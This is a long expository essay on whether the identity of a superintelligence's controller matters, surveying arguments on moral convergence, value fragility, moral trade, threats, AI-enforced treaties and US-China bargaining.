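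Another problem is that hardly anyone has reflected for very long. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, which is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Suppose each takes one-metre steps in random directions. After 100 steps they will typically be about 14 metres apart, and after a million steps about 1.4 kilometres. But if something pulls each of them 1% of the way back towards a landmark before every step, they will eventually be about 10 metres apart and stay roughly that close, even if they started in different countries. The landmark could be a moral truth or something deep in human nature. We can't tell from present agreement whether there is such a landmark, because people who have taken only a few steps from the same spot would be close together either way.

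Past moral progress is not clear evidence that reflection leads people to agree. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democratic. But people brought up with modern values will tend to think that history has moved in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer explanations that have nothing to do with moral truth. Liberal countries may have happened to industrialise first and win the big wars, liberal values may suit economies that need educated workers, or countries may gain more from trade if they resemble one another. None of these causes would keep moving people towards moral truth once AI did all the work.

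Many past reforms also depended on mistreated people protesting and going on strike. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained. On these questions, rulers would have to change their minds without anyone pressuring them.

### Small differences, pushed hard

Although Yudkowsky hoped that humans would converge, he expects most possible AIs to produce a worthless future, partly because he thinks human value is fragile. It has many parts, and losing just one could ruin the future. An AI with no concept of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a machine that simulated a good life. One that overlooked consciousness might fill the galaxies with busy machines that felt nothing.

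In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why this worry should apply only to AI. The nearest thing he has found to a formal argument for it is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can favour the same option in nearly every choice in ordinary life. But a superintelligence can search an enormous range of possible futures for the one that best satisfies its own values. That future may be so strange that the two sets of values no longer agree about it. The best future by one set would then be no better, by the other, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to anyone.

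Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, including those of two people. Some of his friends think that endless repetition or a life in a machine would be fine. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians only want to prevent suffering. The two groups share many habits of thought and read many of the same blogs, but if each had a universe to arrange, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco, where several lines share a track through the city and then split up and end on opposite sides of the map.

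Reflection might make the disagreement worse. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. An AI that tried to resolve its conflicting motives could therefore end up wanting almost anything. Carlsmith replies that human motives are tangled as well, so if the argument is sound, most people may be "paperclippers" to one another, like the imaginary AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips. You could not even trust your future self, who might want something slightly different after reading a book.

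Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclipper. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people who differ slightly now will still have somewhat different values after reflection. The second is that two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection will each find the other's ideal future nearly worthless. Someone else's ideal future is likely to disappoint you only if both claims are true.

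Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about reflection is false in its extreme form, since he expects that slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values. The claim about ideal futures also has exceptions. For example, an agent that wants at least one paperclip would be very happy with a future created by an agent that wants as many as possible. Carlsmith also would not be surprised to find various people's ideal futures "pretty great", though he calls this a hunch and asks for more rigorous work.

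The argument's weakest step is from "slightly different" to "no better than random", because the result depends heavily on how the values differ. Suppose Anna and Ben both want a future with friendship and knowledge. If *f* and *k* are the shares of resources that go to each, Anna scores a future as *f*^0.6 × *k*^0.4 and Ben as *f*^0.4 × *k*^0.6. If Anna controls everything, she puts 60% into friendship and 40% into knowledge, and Ben's score is 92% of his maximum. Making Anna more intelligent does not reduce that figure, because she has already found her ideal division. But if Anna cared only about friendship, she would spend nothing on knowledge, and Ben's score would be zero.

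Yudkowsky's examples of fragility each leave something out entirely, and Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's remark that this is a rather specific way for values to differ slightly. Values that contain the same things in different proportions may therefore not be fragile. Fragility is also plausible when two people want the same thing but define it differently. If Anna and Ben both wanted only pleasure but disagreed about which kinds of machine could feel it, Anna might fill every galaxy with machines that Ben thought felt nothing.

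The argument also assumes that the winner will pursue one consistent goal as hard as possible. Carlsmith doubts that every intelligent agent has to behave this way. He also thinks that a little "niceness" could prevent much of the damage, especially if each side can get most of what it wants from a small share of the resources. For example, Anna might care slightly about how things go by Ben's standards and leave him a few galaxies.

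### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Even if everyone discovered what would make the future good, they would still have to want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would find roughly the right moral view and also be motivated to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be. This is a demanding kind of motivation. A woman who spends her life fighting poverty because she thinks it is the best thing she can do will stop when she learns of something better, but if she does it because she cares about poor people, she may carry on.

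They consider this kind of agreement unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view will probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn the correct view, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If it does not, they may learn the correct view and ignore it, like the many people who believe they should give more but never do.

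If moral realism is false, people have no common moral truth to discover. The best future for a person could still be whichever one they would choose after ideal reflection. But to choose the same future, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust intuitions that contradict a simpler theory and how far they were willing to move from their current beliefs.

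Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probability for agreement, though they think it more likely if moral realism is true. They also question the popular view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or AIs. If the best futures are a very narrow target, having similar brains is not enough to make people agree on them. Something external would have to lead people to agree, such as decisive arguments or experiences whose goodness was obvious to anyone who had them, and these might well persuade aliens and AIs too. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that aligning AI matters enormously but that any human controller would do, because that position seems to need humans to agree with one another but not with AIs, the kind of agreement Moorhouse and MacAskill find least plausible.

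One reply is that the argument for worrying about incomplete agreement assumes that only a narrow range of futures are nearly as good as the best. If the range is wide, rulers can disagree about the details without much loss, as Anna and Ben do when they differ only in proportions. People who were not persuaded by *No Easy Eutopia*, which argues that the range is narrow, therefore have less reason to worry.

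Two rulers might also come to agree by making the same mistake, for instance because their AI advisers had learned from much the same data. The case against expecting people to find and follow the moral truth does not rule this out, but reflection leaves so many choices open that even a shared mistake is less likely.

The choice of ruler might also matter little if rivals disagreed completely. Suppose an American-led future and a Chinese-led one would each achieve about a hundred-millionth of the value that you would create if you had all the power. You would have little reason to prefer one to the other unless your values were unusually close to one side's. The choice of ruler matters most if disagreement is partial, so that some rulers would get a good deal right and others would not.

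Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether someone who expects complete disagreement should simply seek power. They imagine a person who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. In the example above, that would raise the future's value from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what the person could have achieved with total control. Suppose instead that humans, aliens and AIs broadly agree after reflection, and that a future in which we survive would achieve 10% of what is possible. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would then gain about as much. They think a person could raise it by more than that in a lifetime, so they prefer to act as if broad agreement is possible.

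### If most people look after themselves

Many controllers may never try to do what is best for everyone, but that might not matter if self-interest produced the same outcome. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner for their own benefit. Similarly, humanity has become much richer although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could work for the whole future only under a few moral views. The value of a future would have to be the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and people would have to recognise the best experiences when they had them. Even then, the best experiences might be so alien that nobody alive today could have them and still be the same person. Selfish people would also have little reason to create happy strangers, and might create miserable digital servants if it suited them.

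Philanthropy today gives some reason to doubt that wealth makes people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. If rulers' selfish desires never ran out, one might want twice as many blissful copies of himself, and another might want to collect twice as many galaxies.

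Two selfish rulers could agree completely about what makes a life go well and still be enemies, because each wants that life for himself. If both would use the stars in the same way, it would make no difference to an outsider which one won. But if one wanted to make blissful copies of himself and the other wanted to collect things, a utilitarian would much prefer the first, even though neither cares about anyone else.

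Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether altruists would gradually come to own a larger share of wealth. People who care about future generations are likely to save more, so their wealth may grow faster. If they began with 1% of all wealth and it grew by 3% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, they would own half after about 470 years. But patient people are not always altruists. Someone could save for centuries to spread a religion, or to enrich himself if he expected to live that long. And if the first controllers locked in their decisions within a few decades, the altruists' share would have little time to grow.

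### Refusing to reflect, and choosing who advises

A hegemon with unlimited time and advice might still not want to reconsider its goals. Politicians today generally choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find the idea of consulting an idealised version of themselves confusing, or would dislike what that version had become. In their example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might conclude, after countless years of ethical reflection, that their partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere, but few people would cancel the present for that reason.

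A good adviser could explain its reasons, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may mean nothing to them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Unless a ruler already wanted to defer to a wiser version of himself, he would probably disagree.

Other rulers might agree to reflect, but only within limits. One might let his advisers question anything except his religion, and another anything except the belief that biological humans matter most. Both could reflect sincerely for a thousand years without coming any closer to agreement.

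A ruler could also keep reflecting until he got the answer he liked. Suppose only one reflection procedure in a million would conclude that he should rule for ever. If he tried ten million procedures, chosen at random, he would have a 99.995% chance of finding at least one that did. He could then announce, truthfully, that a superintelligence had examined the question for the equivalent of a million years and endorsed his rule. Being able to do so much thinking so easily might help an honest ruler discover the truth, but it would also make this kind of self-deception easy.

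Some rulers might have a reason to let their advisers go further. A believer who wants to do God's will, and not just what he currently thinks it is, should want to know if he has misunderstood it. A Marxist who regards his theory as a science should want to know if it is false. But they could reasonably worry about being misled. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some ideas could be persuasive enough to convert most people who merely considered them, whether or not the ideas were true. A ruler who feared such ideas might ban philosophy altogether, and so would never find out what he had got wrong.

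### Norms from other civilisations

Rulers who never agreed about ethics might still defer to someone more powerful than any of them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members might include galaxy-sized civilisations, alien superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs our universe, if it is a simulation. They might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions, and we might have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms.

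Bostrom suggests several ways such norms could arise. Societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might all develop towards the same values. Civilisations with different values might meet and negotiate. Those too far apart to meet might still coordinate, if each could predict how the others would act and chose its own actions accordingly.

He thinks we might follow these norms out of prudence, since the host may be able to affect things we care about. We might also have moral reasons to follow them. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, we have little reason to think our species knows them better than civilisations that far surpass us at almost everything else.

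If this is right, an American superintelligence and a Chinese one might discover the same norms and follow them in most of the space they controlled. Bostrom allows that the norms might let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own purposes. Who controlled each superintelligence would then matter mainly for how that part was used.

The argument depends on many speculative premises. Bostrom thinks the host probably exists because there are several ways it could. We might be living in a simulation. Space might be infinite and much the same everywhere, in which case it would contain infinitely many civilisations. Some theories in physics imply that there are other universes, and many religions teach that there is a god. But the host's members would also have to agree with one another and care about places they did not control. A superintelligence on Earth would have to work out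 what they wanted, perhaps without ever hearing from them. Its controllers would then have to let it comply, and a ruler who wanted every galaxy for himself might refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that if the reasons for complying are moral rather than self-interested, even a superintelligence might not act on them.

*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a March 2026 LessWrong post, questions several of these premises. Civilisations separated by vast distances would find it hard to negotiate or to check that others kept their promises. Some might prefer to hide, and others might not care what happened elsewhere. If one were far stronger than the rest, its rules would be a form of domination, and the moral reasons for obeying them would be weaker.

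The post also describes early tests of how current language models respond to Bostrom's ideas. Models from different families tended to settle on different positions, and their human-centred outlook was hard to change by giving them different written principles. These results are weak evidence about superintelligence, but so far they give no reason to expect that rival controllers who consulted different AIs would receive the same advice.

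## Could rivals share the future, so that it matters less who leads?

Rivals who never agree about values may still get most of what they want through moral trade. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

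People who directly oppose each other can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out, and both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. Two superpowers arming against each other are in much the same position, but they could save far more.

Ord calls what would happen without a deal the default. Victoria and Paul would each refuse any arrangement they thought worse than the default. If no arrangement on offer is better for both, they can sometimes create one by adding a side payment or tossing a coin over whose project to pursue.

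### A trade in stars

Suppose two powers, the Expanders and the Locals, can divide all the stars within reach. The Expanders value every star equally, while the Locals would get 99.9% of what they want from the nearest 1%. If each power starts with half the near stars and half the far ones, the Locals can offer all their far stars, 49.5% of the total, for the Expanders' near stars, 0.5% of the total.

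| | Expanders get | Locals get |
|---|---|---|
| Expanders rule alone | 100% | Perhaps nothing |
| Locals rule alone | Perhaps nothing | 100% |
| Half each, no trade | 50% | 50% |
| Half each, then trade | 99% | 99.9% |

The Locals could make this trade with much less than half. If they started with 2% of each region, they could offer 1.98% of all the stars for the 0.98% they want but lack, and the Expanders would still gain, going from 98% to 99%. The offer works whenever the Locals start with more than 1% of everything. For them, starting with 2% is therefore almost as good as starting with 50%, and far better than starting with nothing.

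Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* has a similar example, in which people with common-sense moral views build their utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe other differences that would allow trade. One group might want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people might be more willing than others to wait for resources, or to accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

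Two groups might also find a use for the same star that suits them both. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are very blissful and very wise. Or a minority might pay others to change their behaviour. Suppose treating digital minds decently reduces what their owners get from their resources by 1%. A minority with 2% of all resources could compensate everyone else in full and keep about half of what it had.

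A mostly great future is one at least half as good as the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such futures are hard to reach and that, if they are right, compromise of this kind is the most likely way to reach one. It might work even if only a minority of people found the correct moral view and acted on it, though they put the minimum at about one person in a million. Superintelligent negotiators could search for deals that nobody would think of now, and arranging them would take very little effort compared with the gains.

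### When both sides want every star

Trade helps much less when two powers both want every star for incompatible purposes. Suppose one wants to fill the universe with temples to its god, and the other with temples to a different god. If they split the stars evenly, each gets half of what it wants, and any further swap gives one side exactly what the other loses.

A compromise use of each star would help only if each side thought it more than half as good as its favourite use. If a shared temple were worth 80% as much to each side as its favourite, they should build shared temples everywhere. If it were worth 30%, they would do better to keep their stars separate. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that when two views are linear, each view's best use of a star will usually be too specific for a compromise to beat separation. They also point out that groups that seem similar may not be the best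 trading partners, since each group of worshippers would probably gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other group.

The outcome of bargaining between powers like these depends almost entirely on how many stars each holds at the start, so who leads matters nearly as much as it would without trade.

Linear values are unusual today, and the people who hold them are often altruists, so altruists might get an outsized share of the resources that other people would happily sell. But linear values may become more common as people grow very rich or take advice from superintelligent AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, about one in 100 people with linear preferences of any kind will be an altruist. The altruists may also disagree with one another.

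The timing of a bargain therefore matters. People who are not yet rich might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for comfort and security, but they might want the galaxies for themselves once they had all the comfort they could use.

### How threats could spoil a divided future

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he does, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would prefer a world in which Alice had no power.

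The line between trade and extortion is not always clear. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering to pay if they strongly believed such offers made things worse overall. But a superpower that mistreated billions of digital minds could put much more pressure on its neighbours to pay than a meat-eater could put on a vegetarian.

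Even rare threats could ruin a future. Suppose two powers use 99% of their stars well and fill the other 1% with suffering to carry out threats against each other. If a star full of suffering is as bad as a flourishing star is good, they lose only 2% of the possible value. But if it is 100 times as bad, the suffering slightly outweighs the good, making the future worse than an empty universe. A lone ruler with mediocre tastes and nobody to threaten would do far better by achieving 30% of the possible value.

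The severity of the damage therefore depends on the moral view used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through the main possibilities, assuming that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Mostly great future if some threats are carried out? | If nobody can make such threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on total value after subtracting bads; bads not much weightier than goods | Likely | Likely |
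| Same ceiling, but bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goods and bads counted separately, with a ceiling on goods | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| No ceiling; bads not much weightier | Unlikely unless rivals want compatible things | Unlikely unless rivals want compatible things |
| No ceiling; bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless rivals want compatible things |

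Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more ruthless. Few researchers publish on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied it deeply. They would put a lot of effort into preventing threats, even if that required some sacrifice, but doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

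### Treaties that AI could enforce

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to trust that Paul is not secretly eating meat. She can check on him now and then, or they can both put down a deposit that they would lose by cheating. She also has to trust that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and no contract can prove that. Similarly, a government that accepted payment to leave a galaxy wild might never have intended to settle it.

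Governments have the further problem that no court stands above them to enforce their agreements. An AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes could take a court's place. If a president ordered an attack that broke the treaty, his own robots would refuse to carry it out.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, considers several ways to enforce a deal between the United States and China. One is for both countries to agree to grow at matching rates and punish small violations as they happen. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 1 to each side, cheating is worth 5 once and then ends the cooperation, and each side values every round at 90% of the one before. Continued cooperation is worth 10 in total, so neither side should cheat. But the threat of punishment fails if cheating once could win everything, because the victim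 could not retaliate.

Arms control negotiators have faced a version of this problem. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Two rival powers might similarly each give the other some way to disable its own AI systems.

Each country could also bind itself by giving an AI the power to damage that country's own assets if its leaders broke the deal. Or the two countries could jointly build an impartial army to enforce the deal, run by AI systems they had designed together. Leaders could hardly accept such an army, because whoever captured it would rule the world. But Moorhouse thinks it might be acceptable if both sides could confirm its AI systems' goals and that nobody could tamper with those systems.

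Each side would have to verify how much computing power, industry and weaponry the other had, including anything hidden, since inspecting known robots would not reveal a secret factory. Each would also have to confirm that every armed system obeyed the treaty, which would take large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If they built an enforcer together, each would need to rule out that the other's engineers had given it a secret loyalty.

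Moorhouse is fairly unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. He adds that leaders might find these arrangements too strange to trust. An AI that will keep its promises whatever happens could also carry out threats just as reliably, so a treaty that made trade safe would have to forbid using the technology to make threats.

### What a hegemon would have reason to concede

Trade requires at least two parties with something to offer when they make the deal. If the Expanders already held every star, the Locals would have nothing to offer, and the Expanders would keep everything by default. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore list concentrated power among the main obstacles to compromise. They add that a handful of rulers is less likely than a large population to include anyone with the correct moral view. Wide participation is not enough if a majority can ban things that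 it cares little about but a minority values highly.

A hegemon might still make concessions if it doubted its own values. Suppose the Expanders rule alone but think there is a 2% chance that the Locals are right about ethics. Giving the Locals the near stars loses 1% of the possible value if the Locals are wrong, and gains nearly all of it if they are right. If the stakes are equal on both views, the expected gain is about twice the expected loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, for largely the same reason. But this argument would not persuade a ruler who was certain of being right.

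A country becoming a hegemon might also need other countries' help. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have important parts of the computer chip supply chain. New chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries could have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. But they would have to use it before the leader could replace them, and get concessions that the leader could not later withdraw.

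### Dividing the future before anyone has won

The best time for rivals to make a deal may be while each still thinks it could lose. In Forethought's essay on early agreements, Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to take almost everything) and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will end up with 1.

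He assumes both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000, whereas a deal could give each of them 5,000. More generally, the gamble is worth 10,000^*p* units to a country with a chance *p* of winning.

| US chance of winning | Gamble's worth to the US | Gamble's worth to China | Left over for a deal to share |
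|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The United States would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. Above that, it would insist on more than half, and once it was sure of winning, it would have no reason to make a deal. The gains from a deal tend to shrink as evidence about who is ahead comes in, so both countries should want to sign early.

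This result depends heavily on how the two countries value resources. A government that values them linearly would value a coin toss between 10,000 units and 1 at 5,000.5, so it would narrowly reject an even split worth 5,000. It might still sign to avoid a war, or because its citizens did not share its desire for more galaxies. But early deals are least attractive to the rivals who would also find it hardest to trade later.

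MacAskill suggests a less even bargain, in which China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the United States credibly promised to share power and respect Chinese sovereignty. Inspectors could track computing power and AI researchers to check that China was keeping its side. He argues that the United States should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. This follows from Moorhouse's assumptions, under which an 80% chance of 10,000 units is worth only about as much as 1,585 guaranteed units, while the deal would provide 8,000.

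China would still need a reason to believe that America would keep the promise after winning. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly deter a country that dominant. So the means of enforcement would have to be in place before either country pulled ahead, when nobody had much experience with them.

A shorter agreement would be easier to sign. The countries could divide only the resources they expected to use in the next 20 years and negotiate again later. MacAskill gives the example of Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements that helped bring in countries other than the United States. But if one country had become much stronger by the time the agreement expired, it could demand better terms. Knowing this, the countries might race to be the strongest when talks resumed.

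A permanent agreement could lock in a mistake. When the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A government that did not understand what galaxies were worth might likewise give up its claim to them for too little. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of the future anyone can sign away early, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them.

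Effective Altruism Forum commenters suggested several alternatives to Moorhouse's proposal under finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to work out the terms. OscarD worried that two camps spreading through space would fight, threaten each other and waste resources in a race. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with both countries' values represented in it. The two countries could even agree on how it should reflect on ethics and let it decide. Both governments would expect to win if each sincerely believed that honest reflection would vindicate its own system.

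A joint superintelligence would remove the need to police a border between two civilisations, but the governments would have to settle their hardest disagreements while designing it. A less ambitious joint project might be easier to arrange. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would constrain each member more than a purely American project would, and would be more likely to lead to a formal agreement to share the benefits.

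The governments would also need an occasion to negotiate. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that experts agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. When AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene an international convention. A month is very little time to negotiate how to divide the universe, so most of the bargaining would have to happen earlier.

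Michael Dickens, another commenter on the forum, objected to OscarD's plan. If the two governments were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much rather they agreed not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. After that, they could decide what it should do.

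## How different are the visions of the actual contenders?

Rivals have a reason to bargain over the future only if they would use it differently. Scott Alexander expects the American government, the Chinese government under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and a technology company all to do well enough with a superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, disagrees in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), because he thinks they differ in how likely they are to find and adopt better moral ideas. Delaney has more friends from the United States than from China, and wanted to know whether he had a better reason than that to hope America leads.

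### Familiar complaints about the Chinese government

OscarD argues that several common complaints about the CCP, including its persecution of Tibetans, Uighurs and other minorities, matter less over the long run than they do now. He expects the vast majority of people in a CCP-led future, biological or digital, to be culturally Han Chinese, because the government would either assimilate minorities by force or mostly leave them out when it settled space and created digital minds. He calls the persecution deeply tragic, but thinks its present victims would make little difference to a total that included trillions of future people.

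This argument is based on the number of victims and leaves out what their treatment shows about the government. A party that forces people to give up an inconvenient way of life might be no gentler with inconvenient digital minds. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant treats the repression in Xinjiang as evidence about whether to trust Xi Jinping with the future of civilisation.

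Like Alexander, OscarD thinks a government that nobody could overthrow might ease its repression, since it could stop violent rebels with tiny drones instead of policing thoughts in advance. But he concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when they were secure, and that freedom to speak may be worth little if speech can never change anything. He tentatively expects people to have somewhat more personal freedom than Chinese citizens do today.

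He also discounts the usual objection to central planning, that planners can't gather and use information as well as a market can. A superintelligence might do it nearly as well, and would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, which caused one of the deadliest famines in history.

OscarD therefore expects the average person in a CCP-led future to have a fairly good life. Current surveys give some evidence that people can live tolerably well under the party. In the World Happiness Report, which Arepo cited in a comment on the essay, people in China rate their own lives at an average of 5.92 out of 10, close to South Korea's 6.04 and Malaysia's 5.96, though well below Taiwan's 6.67.

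OscarD's approach is broadly utilitarian. He says that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should think considerably worse of a CCP-led future than he does.

### Where new moral ideas come from

Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, OscarD thinks a pleasant future could still miss most of the possible value. He expects the best futures to require moral ideas that hardly anyone holds now, and he prefers an American lead because he thinks American society is more likely to produce them.

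OscarD's evidence is mostly historical. Over recent centuries people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China later, if at all. He also thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, which could matter a great deal if that concern extended to digital minds. He acknowledges that the United States has terrible factory farms. He also grants that concern for animals may come with wealth, in which case China may not have been rich for long enough to develop it.

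In one comparison of 24 large countries, China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03% of national output, compared with 1.44% in the United States. OscarD puts little weight on this. Another commenter, Joseph_Chu, adds that scandals involving the Red Cross have made Chinese people wary of charities, and that many of them expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere.

His other argument is about political institutions. He expects one or a few CCP leaders to keep almost all the power, and doubts they would welcome strange new ideas. If there are moral truths, they probably differ from every present ideology, and a society where people can argue freely has a better chance of finding them. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more pluralistic and open, so he blames the system of government rather than Chinese values.

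Taiwan also gives some hope for a Chinese-led future, since it suggests that Chinese culture is compatible with liberal democracy. But a ruling party that used superintelligence to lock in its own power would preserve the system of government, which is what OscarD objects to.

The claim about moral ideas is weaker than the one about institutions. When a commenter, Kiara, asked how he had accounted for Eastern philosophy, OscarD admitted that his view of Chinese moral philosophy was "vibes-based". He often hears about important Chinese science but rarely about Chinese philosophy, though he knows that most of what he hears comes through Western sources. Joseph_Chu pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality long before utilitarianism emerged in Europe.

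A country's thinkers can also be far ahead of its government. OscarD is most drawn to utilitarianism, effective altruism and concern for all sentient beings and the distant future. He says these ideas are more prominent in the West but still very niche there. An American president or chief executive who controlled a superintelligence would not have to listen to the few people who hold them.

A country might sometimes reach a better outcome without having better moral ideas. Kevin Xia suggests that China's interest in efficiency could lead it to replace farmed meat sooner than the United States, where meat substitutes are more politically divisive. OscarD found this plausible. But efficiency helps animals only because raising them is wasteful, so it wouldn't help digital minds if they were cheaper to run when miserable.

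Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thinks the essay should have asked how the leaders would work out what to do. If a few people held all the power, he argues, it would matter a great deal whether they wanted to become wiser when technology let them. OscarD replied that having very wise advisers probably matters more than enhancing the leaders, though he conceded that leaders might need to be wise themselves. Neither offered evidence on whether American or Chinese leaders would be more eager to become wiser.

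OscarD says he has no particular expertise on China. He is fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his own values, but quite uncertain how much better, and he calls each of his arguments fairly fuzzy.

### Will either government stay the same?

The commenter titotal objects that OscarD treats the CCP's present values as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously more than once in the past century. For example, the party had abolished private business but brought it back after Mao's death. Powerful AI would change the economy far more than that, and titotal suggests that Chinese people who no longer had to work so hard might spend more time on moral philosophy.

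OscarD answers that rulers could use superintelligence to stop such changes. If lock-in happened within a few years of superintelligence, the people now rising through the party would be a reasonable guide to who would be in charge. But if it took two centuries, we could infer very little from today's differences. A century ago, many American states enforced racial segregation, and the CCP was a small party that governed no country.

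The United States may change too. Given recent fears of democratic backsliding, Xia asks whether it would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI, and whether an American lead would still be preferable if it didn't. OscarD agrees that the risk is very real and that AI could make it worse, but says a country at risk of losing its democracy is better than one that is already an autocracy.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters that either country's political system could change. Suppose a mostly great future has a 20% chance if a liberal democracy becomes dominant and a 10% chance if an autocracy does. If neither system changes, the American-led future is 10 percentage points more likely to be mostly great than the Chinese-led one. Now suppose the United States has a 60% chance of still being a democracy when someone locks in the future, and China has a 10% chance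 of having become one. The American-led future then has a 16% chance of being mostly great and the Chinese-led one 11%, which halves the American advantage to 5 percentage points.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion argue that American institutions make bad decisions easier to correct. Voters, courts, the press and independent organisations can restrain a government to some extent, and elections let the country change direction every few years. One participant thinks that if AI suddenly made most workers unnecessary, American voters might turn the country into a welfare state that was capitalist only in name, much as China after Mao became capitalist while still calling itself socialist. This argument concerns the years before lock-in, and it holds only if elections still decide who controls the AI.

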